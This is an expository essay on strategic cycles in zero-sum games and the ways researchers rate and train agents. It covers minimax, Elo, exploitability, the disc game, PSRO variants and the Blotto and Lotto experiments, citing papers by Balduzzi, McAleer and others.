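# Strategic cycles in zero-sum games and whether "win more" is a complete objective

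## What a zero-sum rule settles and what it leaves open

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Chess, Go, two-player poker and rock-paper-scissors are all examples. Game theory more or less began with such games, when John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928, and artificial intelligence researchers have long used them as test beds. Part of the attraction is that everyone can agree on each player's goal, which is to win.

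Comparing players is harder than scoring a single game because many zero-sum games contain strategic cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. Within such a cycle, "win more" does not identify a best player unless the opponents are specified. Researchers seem to disagree about how serious this problem is, and many think game theory solved it long ago.

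### The case that the objective is easy

Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, write that zero-sum games have "a clear evaluation metric". One of the three attractions they list for two-player zero-sum games is that performance against a human expert is an unambiguous measure of a program. Another is that the size of the game tree, the branching diagram of every way a game can unfold, puts games in a natural order of difficulty. Researchers can use this order to choose which game to attempt next, but not to determine what good play in it would be.

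The most important attraction of two-player zero-sum games is that minimax and Nash equilibrium strategies are the same, which is not true of most games. A minimax strategy gives the best guaranteed result against the most damaging opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, usually randomised, from which neither player gains by changing alone. Because the two coincide, a player can in principle choose a strategy before knowing the opponent and never need to adapt.

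Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call the same games "especially tractable". They mention the same overlap of minimax and Nash, and add that solutions are interchangeable and have worst-case guarantees. They also note that a standard calculation finds a solution in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size.

Both papers go on to argue that researchers should spend less effort on two-player zero-sum games, because most situations in life mix conflict with common interest. They grant that these games are easy, but neither tests that claim for long. Hughes and colleagues do note a difficulty. A researcher can also train an agent to win by the widest margin against a fixed set of beatable opponents; against one who always throws rock, the agent should always throw paper. They concede that having to choose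 those opponents "removes some of the advantages". This affects a great deal of practice, since nearly everyone who trains or ranks an agent chooses its opponents somehow. A year earlier, *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) had gone further, stating that in cyclic games "there is no longer a clear objective". Two of its authors, David Balduzzi and Yoram Bachrach, also co-wrote the Hughes paper.

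### Payoff matrices, cycles and ratings

A strategy is a complete rule for playing a game, covering every situation the player might face. A trained agent counts as one strategy. A payoff matrix is a table whose entry in row i, column j is the average result of strategy i against strategy j. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, rock-paper-scissors looks like this:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
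| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both sides have the same options, so the game is symmetric and each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. A set of strategies is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Strategies in such a set can be ranked from top to bottom, unlike the three throws.

Cycles also occur among trained agents. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) compares win rates among three Go programs, Zen and two variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One variant used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which proposes moves. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games.

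Comparing agents also requires a population, which is the weighted set of opponents that an agent trains or competes against. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Against a population that mostly plays rock, the best response is paper.

The Elo rating, the most familiar way of turning match results into a ranking, gives each player a single number. The formula gives the probability that player i beats player j as 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two ratings, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Elo is popular because anyone can estimate a win probability by comparing two ratings. But single numbers always fall on a scale, so they cannot represent a cycle. For the three Go programs, the fitted ratings made the policy version a 59% favourite over the value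 version and the value version a 58% favourite over Zen, but in both pairings the other program was the actual favourite. For rock, paper and scissors, the fit gives three equal ratings and predicts an even contest in every pairing, although the result of every pairing is certain.

### What the minimax theorem guarantees

Von Neumann's theorem concerns finite games in which the players may randomise. Let A be the payoff matrix, x the row player's probabilities over the rows, and y the column player's probabilities over the columns. The row player's average result is then xᵀAy, and the theorem is an equation:

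max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy = V

On the left side of the equation, the row player commits first and openly, and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the column player commits first. Committing first and openly can't help a player, so the left side never exceeds the right. In rock-paper-scissors without randomising, the left side is −1 and the right is +1, the widest possible gap, because a player who hears the other's throw can always beat it. With randomising, a player who chooses each throw with probability one third averages 0 against every reply, even after announcing the plan, so both sides equal 0. V, the value of the game, is always 0 in a symmetric game because both players can guarantee the same payoff.

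Finding an optimal mixture is routine for a small matrix. Some single column is always among the worst replies to a known mixture, so it is enough to find the x that maximizes a number v while averaging at least v against every column. This is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that with more than two players, or with payoffs that don't sum to zero, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in general. Dafoe and colleagues are therefore right about tractability, but the time is polynomial in the size of the game written out in full, and Go is too large to write out.

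Equilibria in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, meaning that players who choose strategies from different equilibria still end up in equilibrium. Suppose the row player uses x from one equilibrium and the column player uses y from another. Since x guarantees the row player at least V and y holds the row player to at most V, the result is exactly V. Neither player can improve on it alone, so the mismatched pair is also an equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Zero Sum Games*, prove this in a few lines. *Strictly Competitive Games*, a lecture chapter, contrasts this with the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. Each can pick a strategy from an equilibrium and the two can still end up apart. Zero-sum players don't have this coordination problem, because each can choose any security strategy (one with the best guarantee)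 regardless of which one the other chose.

That makes "optimal" a property of the strategy itself, defined without specifying an opponent.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, build the modern reply to the problem of cycles on this fact. They begin by granting the difficulty. An agent can maximise its expected return only given some opponent or distribution of opponents, and finding the right distribution may be infeasible; it may not even exist. Their way out is exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses, relative to the value of the game, against its best response. Where the two seats differ, they take J, the average result for player 1, and define the exploitability of a pair of strategies (π₁, π₂) as

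[max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′)] / 2

Exploitability is the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who spends half the time in each seat. In rock-paper-scissors, throwing each option a third of the time has exploitability 0. Throwing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has exploitability 0.25, because an opponent who always throws paper wins that much on average. Always throwing the same option has exploitability 1, the maximum.

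Rudolph and colleagues give two reasons for accepting low exploitability as the objective. First, no opponent can do better than tie on average against a strategy with zero exploitability. Second, they observe that in complex games, strategies with low but nonzero exploitability tend to win reliably against actual opponents. The first reason is a theorem, but the second is an empirical observation that could fail in a particular game.

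How widely the theorem applies depends on why a player plans for the worst case. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that the player may be cautious or may expect the opponent to respond optimally. The minimax rule makes sense for a cautious player against any opponent, but the expectation of an optimal response is wrong for most opponents, including one who always throws rock.

### A second scissors

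Suppose somebody ranks the three throws by their average result against a population with one copy of each. Every throw wins once, loses once and ties with itself, so all three average 0. Now add a second scissors to the population:

- Rock: (0 − 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = +0.25
- Scissors: (−1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0
- Paper: (1 + 0 − 1 − 1) / 4 = −0.25

Rock now ranks first and paper ranks last, even though paper beats rock every time. The rules have not changed, and nobody has learned to play better.

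This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If r, p and s are the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the population, then rock averages s − p, paper averages r − s, and scissors average p − r. The three averages always add up to zero, and they are equal only when the shares are equal. Every possible ranking of the three throws occurs for some choice of shares.

In the 2018 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues work through the same case with agents instead of throws. Three agents form a cycle in which each beats the next about 99% of the time, and on average none is ahead. Adding a second copy of agent C makes the averages favour agent B, only because B beats C. Balduzzi and colleagues call that reading false and add that Elo ratings have the same weakness. They prove that when Elo ratings are fitted, each player's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. For the four-member population of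 throws, if every pair plays equally often, this puts rock about 92 points above scissors and scissors about 92 points above paper. The Elo formula then gives rock a 74% chance of beating paper, although paper always beats rock.

The minimax reply is right about duplicated opponents, because adding a second scissors does not change exploitability. The new row and column are identical to ones already in the matrix, so they bring no new way to win. Always-rock still loses 1 per game to paper, and playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each still loses nothing on average to any opponent. A player can now divide the scissors third between the two copies in any proportion, which creates infinitely many equilibria, but they are all worth 0 and interchangeable.

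### Three meanings of "the objective"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "objective", which people use for the score of one game, the standard for judging an agent over many opponents, and the signal that drives its training. The zero-sum rule fully determines the score, so everyone agrees who won a finished game of chess. It doesn't determine the standard or the training signal. "Win more" sounds complete mainly because it can be read as all three at once.

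The complaint is old. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) identified five separate goals in research on agents that learn alongside other agents, "often left implicit and conflated". One is to use a learning rule to compute an equilibrium. Another is to design an agent that earns a high reward against the opponents it will meet. They argue that for this second purpose, reaching an equilibrium is not a goal in itself.

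An experiment by Rudolph and colleagues shows how much the meanings can differ within a single study. They trained agents more than 7,000 times on five games with hidden information, including a version of Liar's Dice. The score was the ordinary result of each game, while the standard was exploitability, which they computed exactly. The training signal depended on the method. Methods that descend from fictitious play reward an agent for beating the average of earlier agents, while double-oracle methods reward it for beating an equilibrium mixture of them. The simplest methods use self-play, in which an agent trains against its current self or recent copies, with some regularisation, typically a bonus for staying random and a limit on how far the strategy may shift in one update.

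The simple methods did at least as well as the elaborate ones on exploitability, even though their training signal includes neither a best response to a population nor an equilibrium calculation. This is decent evidence that the signal need not resemble the standard used to judge the agent. But the choice of signal still matters. The same researchers warn that naive self-play, without suitable regularisation, can cycle and produce maximally exploitable agents. The bonus for randomness is also not part of the game, so a trainer who adds it gets a stronger agent by asking for something other than "win".

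### Judging by the average, judging by the worst case

Two candidates for the standard have come up so far. One is the average result against a stated population, xᵀAq, where q lists the population's weights. The other is the worst-case result, the minimum over y of xᵀAy, which is exploitability in another guise. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured both on the same players. They took 43 programs from tournaments that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s, in which each match was 1,000 throws long and a program could study its opponent's past throws for patterns. Greenberg and Iocainebot each won one of those tournaments. Some of their scores, with a few fixed strategies for comparison:

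| Player | Average return per match | Loss to the most damaging of the 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| Iocainebot | 255.00 | 5.00 |
| Phasenbott | 232.25 | 111.71 |
| Uniform random | 0.00 | 9.31 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1000.00 |

Uniform random play is the equilibrium strategy. By the worst-case standard nothing can beat it, and its 9.31 is an artefact of taking the maximum over noisy estimates. By the average standard it is mediocre, nearly 290 points behind Greenberg. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that neither figure is enough alone, and rank the programs by return minus exploitability, with equal weight on each. That drops Phasenbott below several programs that earn less. They sensibly add that other weights could suit other contexts, so the final order depends on the weights chosen. Poker researchers have also had to decide how much safety to give up for profit,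 with real money at stake.

Shoham and colleagues had made the same point about human tournaments, asserting that an equilibrium player would not win one. They light-heartedly cited the winner of a 495-person championship in Toronto in 2005, who credited his victory to reading his opponents' minds. Human matches are short, and a random thrower has an even chance in each, so one champion's story proves little. The 1,000-throw matches between programs are much better evidence.

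Anyone who judges programs by their average score has to consider who chose the opponents. In the Billings collection, 18 of the 43 programs were seeds that came with the competition, many of them crude. One always throws rock, one cycles through the throws in order, and one plays the digits of pi. Greenberg's 288 points partly reflect how many such weak opponents were in the field. Shoham and colleagues accept that a designer must name a class of opponents, but insist that the choice of class needs its own justification. Two of them propose a criterion under which an agent must do nearly as well as possible against the named class and secure nearly the minimax value against everyone else.

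Results against a perfect opponent don't show how good a player is either. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on the poker program of that name, points out that an exact equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors ties on average with someone who almost always throws rock, even though the rock player is far easier to exploit.

Nash averaging, introduced by Balduzzi and colleagues, derives the weights from the match results instead of leaving people to choose them. It treats the table of results as a game, computes the most evenly spread of its equilibria, and scores every agent against that mixture. In the four-member population, rock and paper each get a third of the weight, each scissors gets a sixth, and every throw scores 0, as it should. The method is clone invariant, meaning that extra copies of an agent leave the ratings unchanged. However, it cannot make up for a missing opponent. Without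 scissors, all the weight goes to paper, which beats rock. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as its data and that it takes control away from users who may have good reasons to want different weights.

The worst-case standard needs no list of opponents, but it can be computed exactly only for games of limited size. Software released by Rudolph and colleagues can now find exact exploitability in under two minutes on ordinary hardware, for games with millions of distinct situations that a player could face. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) report in *Approximate Exploitability* that the calculation is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points. It is out of reach for no-limit hold'em, which has around 10^160, and Go, which has around 10^170.

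Beyond that frontier, researchers freeze the agent and train a second one, called an exploiter, to beat it. *NashPG* (2025) illustrates the current routine, training a new exploiter from scratch at each checkpoint and adding 1,024 head-to-head games against each rival method. An exploiter's result gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, so if it finds nothing, the agent may be sound or the exploiter may be poor. Timbers and colleagues measured how far such estimates fall short by attacking simple strategies in a simplified hold'em, where they knew each strategy's exact exploitability. Against a player who always calls, the exact figure was 2.33; their learned exploiter found 1.61 and an older hand-designed search found 2.31. Against a player who acts at random, the exact figure was 8.80; the learned exploiter found 8.71 and the older search only 5.69. The estimated worst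 case therefore depends on which exploiters researchers try, even though in theory the worst case doesn't depend on any population of opponents.

A match against a human champion, the measure that Hughes and colleagues called unambiguous, falls somewhere between the two standards. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested their program Ataraxos at Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identities of its 40 pieces. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the game's most decorated player, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. The result is an average against a population of one, but Niemeijer was also a sort of exploiter, and a very good one, because he had the time and the motive to look for a weakness. Sokota and colleagues told him that the program would not adapt to him, spread the games over three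 weeks, and paid him extra for each win or draw. They then widened the population a little by letting visitors to the 2025 world championship play the program, which won 38 of 40 games. These results are strong evidence about play against people, but they don't limit what a trained exploiter might find.

The worst-case standard also has to rank imperfect agents, and outside small games all agents are imperfect. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability distinguishes an even mixture from always-rock and gives always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors the same score, which seems fair. Equal scores are less obviously fair in games without hidden information. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one particular line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs to succeed.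 This would distinguish the two programs, but the result would again depend on the exploiter.

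## Rock-paper-scissors, the disc game and Colonel Blotto: self-play without progress

Self-play became a standard way to train game-playing programs after it produced superhuman play in chess and Go. It always gives the agent an opponent at its own level, and the opponent improves whenever the agent does. In 2019, Balduzzi and colleagues described games in which this stops working. They write that agents in a game with cycles should get stronger, "but against whom is unclear". They proposed growing a population of agents instead of looking for a single best one. The same problem then arises for populations, unless someone can say what makes one better than another.

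### When the opponent makes no difference

In some games, every agent v has a skill f(v), and its average result against an agent w is f(v) − f(w). The agent with the highest f does best against every w, so a trainer could use the same opponent throughout training. Balduzzi and colleagues call such a game transitive. Their definition is stricter than the usual one because it also requires the margins to add: u's margin over v plus v's margin over w must equal u's margin over w.

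Even in a game with a clear ranking, a fixed opponent can become too weak to provide a useful training signal. When win probabilities follow the Elo formula, an agent rated far above its opponent wins almost every game, so a small improvement barely changes the result. Self-play fixes this by keeping the players evenly matched, but it assumes that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones.

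Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Write φ(v, w) for the average result of v against w, and let f(v) be the average of φ(v, w) over all opponents w. Then

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

where c, the cyclic part, is whatever remains after the subtraction. For every agent v, c(v, w) averages to zero over all opponents, so in the cyclic part an agent pays for its wins with losses elsewhere.

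The theorem holds however the opponents are weighted in the average, so it gives no basis for choosing the weights. With rock, paper and scissors weighted equally, f is 0 for every throw and the whole game is cyclic. With a second scissors in the population, rock averages 0.25 and paper −0.25. The transitive part then has rock beating paper by 0.5, so the cyclic part must be −1.5 to give the true result of −1. How much of a game counts as skill therefore depends on the population, as the ranking did.

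### The disc game by hand

The disc game is about the simplest game with a cyclic part and nothing else. Each agent is a point (v₁, v₂) on a disc of radius 1, and its payoff against an agent w is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

Suppose self-play starts at (1, 0) and replaces the agent each round with its exact best response:

| Round | Current agent | Payoff of a challenger v | Best response | Winning margin |
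|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −v₂ | (0, −1) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | −v₁ | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | v₂ | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | v₁ | (1, 0) | 1 |

During training, the agent gets four clear wins in a row and ends up back where it started. The agent (0, 1), which comes three supposed improvements after (1, 0), loses to it by 1.

The equilibrium is the centre of the disc, (0, 0), which ties with every agent. An agent's exploitability is its distance from the centre, and self-play can increase it. An agent at (0.1, 0) loses at most 0.1 per game. Its best response, (0, −1), beats it by 0.1 but can lose by 1, so one round of self-play has made the agent ten times as exploitable.

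Most real training moves an agent in small steps instead of jumping to the best response, but this doesn't help much in the disc game. The direction of steepest improvement against a copy of itself is always at right angles to the line from the centre to the agent, so tiny steps carry the agent around in a circle and larger ones make it spiral outward until it reaches the rim.

*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) shows how to rewrite essentially any symmetric zero-sum game as a weighted sum of disc games, either exactly or as closely as one likes. The paper uses this to study the replicator dynamic, a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies that beat the current average become more common. If the game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, the population orbits it at a constant statistical distance in continuous time and drifts away from it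 in discrete time. Otherwise, the dynamic eliminates some dominated strategies, and the population then orbits among the survivors.

Averaging over an orbit works much better. The four agents in the table average to (0, 0), and a player who picks one of them at random before each game ties on average with everybody. Self-play in the disc game therefore produces all the agents needed for an equilibrium but does not keep them. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues point out that, under a broad class of learning rules, the population averaged over time approaches equilibrium although the population at any given moment may not.

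Fictitious self-play trains each new agent against a uniform mixture of all the previous ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) credits this method with overcoming the cycles but notes that the agent can spend many games on much weaker opponents, from which it learns little. Rudolph and colleagues relied on another remedy, regularisation. In the disc game, a slight pull toward the centre at every step turns the circle into an inward spiral, provided the steps are short enough. The failure is specific to naive self-play and fairly easy to fix if the trainer wants an equilibrium.

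### The same question in evolutionary computation

Researchers in evolutionary computation had already run into this problem. In coevolution, they breed programs by making them compete with one another, so a program's fitness depends on which rivals are in the population. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006) explain in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* that this removes the need to specify a fixed evaluation function, but the evaluation that emerges may be unstable and prevent reliable progress.

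Edwin de Jong (2004), in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, argues that researchers have to choose a solution concept, a definition of what the search is for, before they can talk about progress. It might be the program that passes the most tests, an equilibrium mixture, or the Pareto front, which is the set of programs that cannot do better on one test without doing worse on another. All three throws in rock-paper-scissors are on the Pareto front. Rosin's method from the 1990s alternated between looking for a strategy that beats every archived opponent and looking for an opponent that beats every archived strategy. De Jong observes that this method stalls when there are trade-offs. For example, once the archive contains rock, paper and scissors, no throw beats all of it.

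De Jong also gives an example of how a search can lose an ability it has already found. A program passes test A but fails test B, and the algorithm discards A as the less informative test. The search then finds a program that passes B but fails A. Without A, the new program looks strictly better, so it replaces the old one and the search loses the ability to pass A. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack, who were using game theory to analyse coevolution by 2000, later built a memory that stores what the search has found as an equilibrium mixture. Ficici then showed that the solution concept behind the conventional coevolutionary algorithm doesn't guarantee steady improvement. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge a large overlap with this work but don't make a comparison, because coevolution often involves different roles, such as predator and prey.

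### Judging a population instead of an agent

Balduzzi and colleagues chose a geometric solution concept. In the payoff matrix for rock-paper-scissors, rock's row is (0, −1, 1) and paper's is (1, 0, −1), so a player who throws each half the time has the row (0.5, −0.5, 0). The "gamescape" of a population is the set of all rows its members can produce by mixing. For the three throws it is a triangle, and adding a second scissors leaves an equivalent triangle. In a transitive game the gamescape is a line with the best agent at one end, and getting better in the ordinary sense means moving toward that end. A cyclic game has no such end, so they propose enlarging the gamescape.

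To compare two populations P and Q, they let one side choose a mixture from P and the other a mixture from Q, and take the value of the resulting game:

v(P, Q) = pᵀAq

Here A holds the results of P's members against Q's, and p and q are equilibrium mixtures. This quantity is called relative population performance. If agents have a strict ranking, it compares only the best member of P with the best member of Q.

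This score does not rank populations, because they can form a cycle just as the throws do. Let P be rock and paper, and let Q be paper and scissors. P's best mixture against Q is one third rock and two thirds paper, which loses by 1/3 on average. By symmetry, paper and scissors lose by 1/3 to scissors and rock, and scissors and rock lose by 1/3 to rock and paper. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if one population can play every mixture available to another, it does at least as well as the other against any third population. Training that only adds agents therefore never lowers a population's performance against any opponents.

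That leaves the question of which agents to add.

### Policy-space response oracles

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a general procedure called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which extends the older double oracle algorithm. It works like this:

1. Start with a small population of agents, perhaps just one.
2. Play every member against every other and record the averages in a payoff matrix.
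3. Use the matrix to choose a weighting over the members.
4. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against opponents drawn with those weights. The training method, usually reinforcement learning, is the "oracle".
5. Add the new agent to the population and return to step 2.

The versions differ in step 3, where the trainer decides what "win more" means for the next agent. Balduzzi and colleagues compare three versions. The last column of this table shows what a new agent's objective would be under each one if the population were rock, paper and two copies of scissors.

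| Version | Score of a new agent v | With rock, paper and two scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Average of φ(v, wᵢ) over all members wᵢ | Half the opponents throw scissors, so rock is best with 0.25 |
| Nash | Average of φ(v, wᵢ) weighted by an equilibrium of the matrix | Each throw has a third of the weight, so every reply scores 0 |
| Rectified Nash | The Nash average with every loss counted as 0 | Every throw scores 1/3 for its one win |

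The uniform version is a form of fictitious play, and Balduzzi and colleagues say they don't understand its effect on the gamescape. In a transitive game, the Nash version is the same as ordinary self-play because it puts all the weight on the best agent.

In the rectified version, each agent that the equilibrium uses becomes the starting point for a new one, which trains against the members of the population that its parent beats or ties. Balduzzi and colleagues describe this as encouraging agents to "amplify their strengths and ignore their weaknesses". The disc game shows the reasoning. Suppose three agents are equally spaced around a small circle, forming a rock-paper-scissors cycle. If each trains against the agent it beats, it moves outward and the triangle grows. If each instead trains against the agent that beats it, rock becomes more like scissors to counter paper, and likewise for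 the others, so all three move inward and the triangle shrinks.

Researchers can use an equilibrium to choose training opponents without using the same equilibrium to judge the result. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, published in 2026, observes that standard PSRO typically uses one fixed rule for both.

### Why reaching equilibrium may not finish a game

The Nash version looks sufficient for someone who wants low exploitability, since it eventually reaches an equilibrium in any finite game with exact best responses. Balduzzi and colleagues designed the rectified version because they think a player should want more than low exploitability.

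Their argument is easiest to see in rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option that scores 0 against everything. Always choosing that option is an equilibrium strategy with zero exploitability. If the Nash version of PSRO starts with this agent, it stops immediately because no reply scores above 0. The game is solved by the minimax standard, but the population hasn't found rock, paper or scissors, so it has no strategy that beats an opponent who always plays rock.

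The disc game has the same feature without an extra rule. Take three agents spaced evenly around the rim and three more around a circle a tenth as wide. Each population has a mixture that averages to the centre, so neither can beat the other and their relative performance is 0. But against an opponent who always plays one of the three rim points, the best agent on the rim wins by 0.87 and the best one on the small circle by 0.087. Relative population performance doesn't measure this difference, so Balduzzi and colleagues add a second measure, effective diversity, which is the sum of pᵢpⱼ·max(φ(wᵢ, wⱼ), 0) over all pairs, where p is the population's equilibrium. It is about 0.29 for the rim and 0.003 for the small circle. The rectified version is designed to increase it.

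A defender of minimax play can fairly answer that these extra winnings come only from opponents who play badly, and that the player doesn't know in advance which opponents it will face. Having a population of specialists also doesn't determine which one to use against an unfamiliar opponent. Still, the forced tie shows that zero exploitability and mastery of a game are different goals. Whether the difference matters depends on whether the player expects to meet weak opponents and can recognise them in time.

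### The Blotto and Lotto experiments

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the algorithms on two games about dividing resources. In their version of one, Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among 3 areas. Whoever puts more coins in an area takes it, and whoever takes more areas wins. Cycles are easy to find. For example, (5, 5, 0) beats (4, 3, 3), which beats (6, 2, 2), which beats (5, 5, 0). Blotto is an extreme choice because it lacks the spinning-top shape of many other games, which have fewer cycles among the strongest players.

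The other game, differentiable Lotto, has nine customers at random points in a square. Each agent divides one unit of mass among a set of servers and chooses where to put them, within a limit on how far they spread. Customers split their business among the servers, favouring the nearest, and an agent's payoff is the business its servers attract minus the business its opponent's servers attract. Payoffs change smoothly as the servers move, so agents can learn by plain gradient ascent, whereas in Blotto they learned by reinforcement learning.

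Balduzzi and colleagues ran experiments on 1,000 games of Blotto and 500 of Lotto, giving every algorithm the same budget of oracle calls and comparing the resulting populations by relative performance. The rectified version beat each of the others in both games across a wide range of budgets. The uniform and Nash versions performed about equally, and self-play came last. In Lotto, they also tracked the area of the gamescape, which grew overall under every algorithm but increased at every step only under the rectified version.

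Self-play came last partly because of how the comparison was set up. It outputs a single agent, which has little chance against a whole population in a highly cyclic game. When Balduzzi and colleagues let self-play keep every agent it had produced, it still came last in Lotto, but by less. In Blotto it slightly outperformed both the uniform and Nash versions of PSRO, which surprised them. The disc game makes this result less surprising, because the four agents that self-play passes through there can each be beaten, but a mixture of them cannot. For Blotto at least, keeping the old agents seems to have mattered more than choosing good weights for them.

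Some other choices probably affected the results. The budget left out the computation needed to play members against each other, which grows with the square of the population size, although Balduzzi and colleagues considered their populations small enough for this not to matter much. They mainly judged each algorithm by how its population performed against those of rival algorithms. Exploitability would have been a useful check, and easy to compute in Blotto, because there are only 66 ways to divide 10 coins among 3 areas and a linear program solves a game of that size immediately.

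### Where rectified Nash gets stuck

A year later, McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, gave a four-strategy game in which the rectified version never reaches equilibrium:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The fourth strategy beats every throw, so the equilibrium is to always play it. Suppose the population starts with rock. The algorithm adds paper, the best response to rock. Paper then has all the equilibrium weight, so the algorithm adds scissors. The equilibrium now gives each throw a weight of one third. Rock beats or ties rock and scissors, so its successor trains against an even mixture of those two. Rock scores 0.5 against that mixture and the fourth strategy scores only 0.4, so the best successor to rock is rock.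 The same happens with paper and scissors, so the algorithm adds nothing new and stops with a population that loses 0.4 per game to the fourth strategy. The plain Nash version would have added the fourth strategy, because it scores 0.4 against an even mixture of all three throws, while each throw scores 0.

McAleer and colleagues follow the verbal description of the algorithm, in which the parent's results determine which opponents the successor meets. The formula in the 2019 paper instead keeps all the opponents and counts the new agent's losses as zero. Under that formula, each throw scores 1/3 and the fourth strategy scores 0.4, so the algorithm finds the fourth strategy and the counterexample fails. Lowering its winning margin from 0.4 to 0.3 restores the counterexample. The strategy still beats everything but scores less than 1/3, so the algorithm misses it under either reading.

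This failure also counts against Balduzzi and colleagues' goal of uncovering all the strategic components of a game, because here the algorithm misses the most important one. They had anticipated a different weakness, in which every agent has its own flaw and the algorithm produces many narrow specialists to exploit those flaws.

Tests on other games point the same way. In five random symmetric games that McAleer and colleagues generated, each with 60 strategies and payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the rectified version rarely came close to equilibrium. It also never reached low exploitability in Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) had already reported that the rectified version settled too early on exploitable populations in small poker games, but noted that its inventors meant it only for symmetric games, which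 poker is not. That caveat doesn't apply to the later Leduc test, because McAleer and colleagues made the game symmetric by training a single agent to play either seat. They were promoting their own algorithm, which trains several agents in parallel and freezes each one once it stops improving, but the counterexample is a proof that anyone can check by hand.

### Exploitability for populations

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, question the gamescape as an objective. They prove that enlarging it is neither sufficient nor necessary for getting closer to an equilibrium. They argue that this is because the gamescape depends on which opponents are in the matrix, and because rewarding variety in the results can encourage an agent to lose on purpose.

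Suppose the only opponent in the matrix always throws rock. A population containing only the forced tie always averages 0. A population of paper and scissors can average anything from −1 to 1, so its gamescape is much larger. But against an opponent who can choose any throw, even its safest mixture can lose an average of 1/3 per game, while the forced tie never loses.

Yao and colleagues propose judging a population by its population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its members can achieve. Exploitability is measured against every possible opponent, including those nobody has trained yet. Population exploitability is 1 for rock alone, 1/3 for rock and paper, and 0 for all three throws. Adding an agent never raises it. This measure extends the minimax reply from agents to populations, and it ranks any two populations without reference to a third, which relative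 population performance cannot do.

It is harder to use as a guide to training, because the matrix that PSRO works from doesn't contain it. Given only rock and paper, the Nash version puts all its weight on paper, which has exploitability 1. One mixture of the two has exploitability 1/3, but finding it requires knowing about scissors. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that the problem is general. For any rule that chooses a single opponent mixture from the population's own results, as the uniform and Nash versions do, and for any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which PSRO either misses the equilibrium or adds every strategy before reaching it. In games built this way, a rule with access to the full payoff matrix can need only two more steps than the number of strategies the equilibrium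 uses.

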